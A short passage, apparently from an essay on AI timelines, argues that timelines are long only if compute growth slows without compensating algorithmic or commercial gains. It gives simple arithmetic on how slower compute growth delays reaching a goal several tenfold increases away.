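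Timelines will be long only if compute growth slows and other sources of progress don't make up for it. Algorithmic progress would have to depend heavily on growing compute budgets, as the LSTM experiments suggest, and reinforcement learning would have to continue to need as much compute as Ord estimates. Companies would also have to find that customers won't pay enough to justify the next tenfold increase.

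Timelines are long only if the goal is also several tenfold increases in compute away. If one more is enough, slowing compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year delays the goal by only about a year. If five are needed, the same slowdown lengthens the wait from seven years to almost thirteen.
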